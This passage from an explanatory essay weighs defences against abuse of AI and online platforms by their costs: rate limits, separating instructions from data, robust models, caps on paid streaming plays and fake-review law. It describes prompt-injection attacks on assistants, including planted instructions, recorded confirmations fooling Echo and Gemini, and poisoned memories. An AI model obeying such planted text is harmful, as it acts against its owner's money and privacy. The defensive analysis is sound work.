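The campaign would still work at least half the time after any of these changes. The shop can therefore choose the one that burdens honest customers and sellers least, provided it also considers how the seller running the campaign would respond.

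### Limiting attempts

An identity check raises the price of each account, and a rate limit reduces what one account can do. Raff and colleagues recommend a barrier that is harder or riskier to get past than the model, such as a credit card at sign-up. A phone number alone is a weak barrier where verifications cost a few cents. Asking for an identity document would stop more fake accounts, but it would turn away people who have none or who need privacy, such as someone hiding from an abusive partner.

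Limiting the number of attempts makes an attack unprofitable only if the allowed attempts earn less than the attack cost to prepare. If each attempt makes $2 on average and preparation cost $5,000, an attacker limited to 1,000 attempts loses $3,000. An attacker with no preparation costs would still make $2,000, so the limit would only cap the damage.

Attackers usually respond to a limit per account by opening more accounts, so a shop can apply the limit to each item instead. If it counts no more than five co-visitations a week from accounts under a month old, the 39 fake ones in the earlier example would take almost eight weeks, twice the length of the seller's campaign. New products that really are popular would also rise more slowly. The seller could wait a month for the accounts to age, but would have to pay for network addresses in the meantime and would give the fraud team longer to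 find the accounts.

### Making attacks fail

An input filter is meant to detect an attack before the model acts on it. Filters work much better against attackers who don't know about them, as tests of the best AudioHijack detector showed. Operators should therefore estimate an attacker's profit using the detection rate against attackers who adapt to the filter.

Separating instructions from data makes a planted instruction less useful to an attacker, even if no filter recognises it. Ordinary software should enforce this separation where possible, because a model can ignore a written warning not to follow instructions in the data. For example, an assistant's software could decide which tools a request needs before the model reads anything written by a stranger. If a user asks what is on their calendar, the software would allow the assistant to read the calendar but not to open a window in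 the user's home, whatever the event titles contain.

This makes the assistant less convenient, since it needs further permission to carry out a request such as "do what this email asks". The defence also does nothing about false praise, so an attacker who can't control the assistant's tools can still try to influence its advice.

Operators can also add a check that doesn't depend on the model. For telephone voice checks, Raff and colleagues suggest accepting calls only from devices that the customer has registered. A thief would then need to take over or fake the customer's number as well as imitate their voice. However, a customer who had just lost their phone would need another way in. Raff and colleagues also describe how criminals obtained $77 million by using stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax service. They recommend in-person registration and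 a cryptographic key (a secret code that proves identity) instead of a better face check.

Regular retraining can also make a prepared attack stop working. Raff and colleagues call quarterly retraining a slow version of this defence. The ALIF voice recordings still worked after the recognisers they targeted had changed, so operators should test retraining before relying on it.

### How often a flag is right

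A detector's accuracy doesn't tell an operator how many of the accounts it flags are fraudulent. That also depends on how common fraud is. Let *f* be the share of accounts that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *a* the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{df}{df + a(1-f)}$$

Here are the results for 10,000 accounts and a detector that catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts:

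| | 8% of accounts are fraudulent | 0.1% of accounts are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 800 | 10 |
| Fraudulent accounts flagged | 720 | 9 |
| Honest accounts flagged | 92 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 8% |

In the first case, an operator could reasonably hold back payments automatically and let people appeal. In the second, doing so would punish about 11 honest customers for every fraudster, so a flag should lead only to another check. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 8% to 89% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but the two checks together would catch 81% of the fraud instead of 90%. In practice, the same unusual but honest behaviour may trigger both checks, such as a night worker playing music for 12 hours at a time.

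An operator needs a rough estimate of *f* to choose between these responses, and can get one by investigating a random sample of accounts, as described earlier. Raff and colleagues recommend that every operator run such audits regularly, even if it isn't worried about attacks.

### When robust training is worth its errors

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, treat the choice between an ordinary and a robust model as a game. The operator picks one of the two models, and the attacker decides whether to attack, without either knowing the other's choice. Let *A* be a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, *R* its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered, and *ρ* the share of inputs that the attacker alters. The model's overall accuracy is

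$$(1-\rho)A + \rho R$$

Switching to the robust model lowers *A* by some amount Δ*A* and raises *R* by Δ*R*. If both models cost the same to run and every error is equally harmful, the switch is worthwhile only when

$$\rho > \frac{\Delta A}{\Delta A + \Delta R}$$

Samsinger and colleagues applied this to published models that sort small photographs into ten categories. In one case, robust training reduced accuracy on ordinary photos from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the robust model was better overall only if an attacker altered more than about 17% of the photos. With models from another study, a mild form of robust training became worthwhile at about 10% and a stronger form at about 30%. Samsinger and colleagues think the real share may be as low as 1%, in which case the operator should keep the ordinary model even if the attacker always attacks.

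The earlier rule from Raff and colleagues, *z* = *Ap*, is a special case of this one, in which the ordinary model fails on every attack and the robust model handles altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. For the model that lost 7.9 points of accuracy, it gives a threshold of about 8% instead of 17%, because it leaves out the many altered photos that the robust model still got wrong. An operator who believes a supplier's claim that a robust model stops all attacks will switch to it too early.

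The threshold can change much more if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does *h* times as much harm, Δ*R* counts *h* times as much, so the 17% threshold falls to about 2% when *h* is 10 and 0.2% when *h* is 100. A robust model could therefore make sense for a voice agent that can send money but not for one that plays music. These thresholds come from photo models, so a voice service has to measure its own Δ*A* and Δ*R*. Raff and colleagues report that training a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one.

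The game also shows when attacking makes sense. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, *r* the reward for a success and *l* the extra loss from a failure. Once the preparation is done, a rational attacker goes ahead if the success rate is higher than

$$\frac{c + l}{r + l}$$

In the earlier example of a $1 attempt and a $50 reward, the break-even rate was 2%. If each failure also costs the attacker a $10 account, the rate rises to about 18%. Closing accounts after failed attempts could therefore deter more attackers than a better model would, though some honest users would also lose their accounts.

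Samsinger and colleagues expect this threshold to be close to zero in practice, because most such attacks go unpunished and each attempt costs little compared with the reward. This reasoning fits someone testing altered audio at 0.4 cents a query, but not a royalty fraudster who has to pay for a $10 subscription for every bot account.

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models mainly for governments, banks, and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. Robust models also make sense when attackers can study the model directly. For example, researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found pieces of text that made it treat malicious files as harmless. Anyone could buy the program and do the same, so limits on accounts or queries wouldn't have helped. A smart speaker that recognises commands on the device has a similar weakness.

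### Reducing what a success is worth

A confirmation gives the owner a chance to stop an attack that has already deceived the model. But an Echo accepted a recorded "yes", and Gemini accepted one "yes" as the answer to two questions. Confirming on a phone screen that shows the exact action and amount is safer than answering a spoken question, because an attacker who controls the conversation doesn't control the screen. People stop reading confirmations if they see too many, so an operator should save them for actions that spend money, share private data or can't be undone.

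Narrow permissions limit the damage when nobody notices the attack. A voice agent that summarises podcasts doesn't need permission to send email, and a link from a company's blog doesn't need permission to write to an assistant's memory. An operator can also limit spending on purchases, though users will occasionally find this annoying. An attacker can get around a $20 limit per order by placing many small orders, so the operator also needs a daily limit.

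Delaying payment gives the operator time to detect fraud before paying out. The delay has to be longer than detection usually takes, which was more than 100 days for fake reviews on Amazon. Honest sellers and musicians also have to wait for their money, which is hardest on the smallest ones.

Detection alone has to be very good when a successful attack earns much more than it costs. Each of Michael Smith's bot accounts could earn about $95 a month against a $10 subscription, so a streaming service would have to withhold nearly 90% of that revenue to make the account unprofitable. If the service paid for no more than 100 plays per account per day, the account could earn at most $15 a month, and withholding just over a third of that would be enough.

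### Changing who gets the subscription money

A pro-rata pool makes bot accounts profitable because a subscriber who plays more music directs more of the pool. Let *β* be the share of subscription fees that goes to artists, and *δ* the total cost of running a bot account, measured in subscription fees. In a large pool, the account makes money if its undetected plays exceed the average subscriber's by a factor of more than

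$$\frac{\delta}{\beta}$$

If artists get 70% of fees and the bot account costs only its own fee, the factor is about 1.43. With a $10 fee and a payout of half a cent per play, the average subscriber plays about 47 songs a day, and the bot account breaks even at 67 songs a day, as calculated earlier.

A cap on paid plays can stop a bot account from making a profit without the operator having to detect it. At half a cent each, 60 paid plays a day for 30 days earn $9, which doesn't cover a $10 fee. People could still listen to as much music as they liked, but artists with very devoted listeners would earn less. The cap might also have to be lower than 60, because the pool would be divided among fewer plays, and if that raised the payment per play by more than about 11%, the bot account would be profitable again. With a family plan at $2.50 per account, a fraudster would still make $6.50 from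 each account, so the operator has to base the cap on the cheapest account available, which in this case would mean 16 plays a day.

Deezer has a less strict version of this rule. According to *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025), a Deezer user's plays earn much less after the first 1,000. If the limit is monthly, those first 1,000 plays earn about $5 at half a cent each, which is half of a $10 fee but twice the cost of the family-plan account.

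Another solution is to give each subscriber's fee only to the artists that subscriber played, which researchers call a user-centric rule. In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) call a rule fraud-proof if nobody can create fake subscribers and get back more than those subscribers' fees. They prove that the user-centric rule is fraud-proof and that a pro-rata pool is not. They also propose a third rule, which I'll call scaled payment, in which the company takes a larger commission from people who listen less.

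Suppose, for a very small example, that a service has three subscribers who pay $10 each, and that it passes on $21 of the $30. One subscriber is a bot that plays only the fraudster's songs. The table shows how much money each account directs to the artists it plays:

| Subscriber | Plays | Pro-rata pool | User-centric payment | Scaled payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual listener | 100 | $1.05 | $7.00 | $2.75 |
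| Regular listener | 300 | $3.15 | $7.00 | $8.25 |
| Bot account | 1,600 | $16.80 | $7.00 | $10.00 |

The fraudster makes $6.80 under the pro-rata pool, loses $3 under user-centric payment, and breaks even under scaled payment before any running costs. Scaled payment gives every play the same value, 2.75 cents here, until a subscriber's plays use up the $10 fee.

User-centric payment also limits how much money fans can direct to an artist. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks, *Sleepify*, and asked fans to play it while they slept. Those plays took money from other artists because royalties came from a pro-rata pool, whereas a user-centric rule would have let the fans redirect only their own fees.

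This protection works only if the fraudster pays the fee. Someone who subscribes with a stolen card gets $7 without paying anything, until the card's owner complains, and someone who takes over a real customer's account can redirect that customer's money. Free trials create the same problem if the service pays royalties on them. Fraudsters would probably turn to these methods if a large service changed its rule, so the service would need to check payments and protect accounts more carefully.

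The change would also affect honest artists' pay. In the example, a play by the casual listener is worth 7 cents under user-centric payment, 16 times as much as a play by the heaviest user. Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fraud-proof rule can guarantee a fixed limit on such differences between artists. They compared three fraud-proof rules using the listening histories of about 583,000 people, and scaled payment came closest to equal pay per play. Equal pay per play may not be fair, however, because it gives heavy listeners more influence over where everyone's money goes.

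Ghosh and colleagues also argue that pro-rata payment makes fraud hard to find. They show that identifying the group of artists with the most suspicious profits is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But this result concerns the worst case, and a service can catch a lot of fraud without finding that exact group.

Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends the pro-rata pool. If detection keeps each bot account's plays close enough to the average, no artist gains by cheating. Even when detection is weaker, fake plays can't increase without limit, because each one reduces the value of all the others.

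That limit can still be very high. Suppose artists get 70% of fees, and a bot account costs 1.2 times the fee and can make three times the average number of plays without detection. Total plays could then approach 2.8 times the genuine ones by Yu's formula, so about 64% of all plays would be fake. Yu suggests a compromise in which the service pays part of the money pro rata and the rest by the user-centric rule. With these figures, fraud becomes unprofitable if the pro-rata part is no more than about 36%.

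Yu is also sceptical of Spotify's rule that a track must reach 1,000 plays in a year to earn royalties. A low threshold doesn't affect fraudsters who already exceed it, and a slightly higher one can lead them to buy more fake plays. If Smith had 300,000 songs, they averaged more than 2,500 plays each per year, so the rule wouldn't have stopped him. The rule would have excluded many honest musicians with small audiences.

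### Deezer's measures against fake plays

Deezer has published more about its response to AI-generated music than most services have. Since January 2025, it has used a detector to find fully AI-generated tracks and has kept them out of its recommendations. It also withholds royalties for plays it considers fraudulent. In July 2026, it announced that it would take down AI-generated tracks that were used for fraud or had not been played for at least six months (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

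Withholding royalties directly reduces a fraudster's revenue. Keeping a track out of recommendations makes it harder for real listeners to find, but bots can still play it. Taking the track down forces the fraudster to upload another, which costs little when software writes the songs. Fraudsters can also use music that is only partly AI-generated, which Deezer's detector doesn't usually tag.

Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. The share for AI-generated tracks varied by month, according to Deezer (2026), so 85% is probably the peak rather than the average. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives 85% for 2025 and "up to 70%" for current plays.

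AI-generated tracks receive only 1% to 3% of Deezer's plays. Even if 85% of those plays were fraudulent all year, the fraudulent ones would make up about a tenth to a third of the fraud Deezer found. Most of the fraud must therefore involve other music, which the new takedowns won't affect.

These figures need independent confirmation, because Deezer both detects and counts the fraud and has sold its AI-music detector to other companies since January 2026. It reports that the detector misses about two in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. Those error rates don't show how often Deezer mistakes a keen listener for a bot.

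Despite Deezer's measures, uploads of AI-generated music to the service rose from about 10,000 tracks a day in January 2025 to nearly 90,000 in June 2026. This doesn't prove that the measures failed. Distributors often send the same recording to many services at once, so a fraudster may upload a song to Deezer even if all the profit comes from elsewhere.

### Raising the expected loss

To deter fraud, a penalty has to go beyond taking back the proceeds, as Smith's prison sentence did, or the chance of getting caught has to be very high. A fraudster with a 30% chance of having to return all the money still keeps 70% of it on average.

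Tracing can raise that chance without much burden on ordinary users. A fraudster may have thousands of bot accounts but needs only a few bank accounts to receive the money. Ghosh and colleagues note that every fake artist needs identification and banking details. A service can therefore apply stricter checks to the people it pays than to listeners, and look for groups of artists who share a bank account. Fraudsters may respond by paying other people to receive the money, but this costs them a share of it and adds people who could testify against them.

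US law has also increased what a business can lose by using fake reviews. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has specifically banned them since 21 October 2024. Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* explains that a business can be liable if it knew or should have known that a review was fake, and that the penalty can reach $53,088 per violation.

The maximum penalty is far larger than the profit from one review. In the earlier example, a $19.37 review that led to four extra sales would make the seller $12.63. A one in 4,200 chance of the maximum penalty would cancel that profit. This assumes that the FTC could find the seller and collect the money, but a seller in another country may never pay.

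According to Mondaq's *Early Reviews Are In*, the rule also bans rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative, company websites that pose as independent sources of reviews, and fake followers or views that misrepresent someone's influence on social media. A kettle maker that set up a supposedly independent ranking site to influence AI assistants could break the rule. Fake clicks recorded only by a shop's recommender system are less clearly covered, because they don't misrepresent anyone's influence on social media.

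The FTC first used the rule publicly on 22 December 2025, 14 months after it took effect, when it sent warning letters to ten companies and gave them five days to respond. The FTC hadn't determined that any of them had broken the rule, according to Mondaq's *FTC Warns Companies Of Potential Violations Of The Consumer Review Rule*.

Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) compares two lawsuits that followed in October 2026. The FTC accuses Digital Forensics of taking at least $60 million from customers through false promises to help victims of sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. It alleges that the company had employees post fake reviews and paid other people, including rideshare drivers, to write more. Two counts in that case rely on the new rule.

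The FTC also alleges that many reviews of GovAssist, a passport service, were fake. The new rule's ban on fake reviews applies only to those who created, bought or sold them. The FTC's complaint doesn't identify who wrote or bought the reviews, so it sued under an older, general ban on deceptive practices. Dishonest sellers therefore have a reason to use intermediaries, and a platform that keeps records of who recruited and paid reviewers could make the law much more effective. Both cases were unproven when the FTC announced them.

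### When attackers' costs fall

All these calculations use today's prices, and an attacker's costs can fall quickly. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models for now, but they accept that the balance will change. If a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in, so they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

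Labour accounts for $800 of the kettle seller's $1,020 campaign cost, including preparation. If software did 90% of that work at no cost, the campaign would cost $300 and the expected profit would rise from $780 to $1,500. A defence just strong enough to make the original campaign unprofitable would not stop the cheaper one from making a profit.

Operators can prepare by repeating the calculation with labour costs at a tenth of today's. They can also prefer defences that still work when an attacker's labour is cheap. Better software can make a bot behave more like a person, but it doesn't reduce the subscription fee or raise a cap on paid plays. Defenders can use better software too, for example to investigate more flagged accounts, but they still need to find out whether it helps them as much as it helps attackers.

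### Which defence to try first

| Threat | Defence to try first | What it changes | Burden on honest users | Likely response from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or injected commands | Narrow permissions, and confirmation on a screen for serious actions | Payoff | Extra steps for some requests | Many small actions that need no confirmation |
| Cloned voice on the telephone | A registered phone, and a delay before large transfers | Success rate and payoff | Trouble for customers with a new or lost phone | Deceiving the help desk or taking over the number |
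| Fake views in a shop | A limit on how much new accounts can affect one item | Useful attempts | Slower rise for popular new products | Older accounts or paid customers |
| Fake plays in a pro-rata pool | A cap on paid plays that earns less than the cheapest account costs, or user-centric payment | Payoff | Lower income for artists with devoted listeners | Stolen cards and hijacked accounts |
| Planted text and memories | No access to memory for outside text, and a named source for each recommendation | Success rate | Less convenience and longer answers | False facts on several believable sites |
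| Fake reviews | Faster removal, and records of who paid for them | Payoff and expected loss | Delays for some genuine reviews | Intermediaries and sellers abroad |
| Altered inputs to a model that attackers can study | A robust model, if attacks are common or harmful enough | Success rate | More ordinary errors | New attacks designed for that model |
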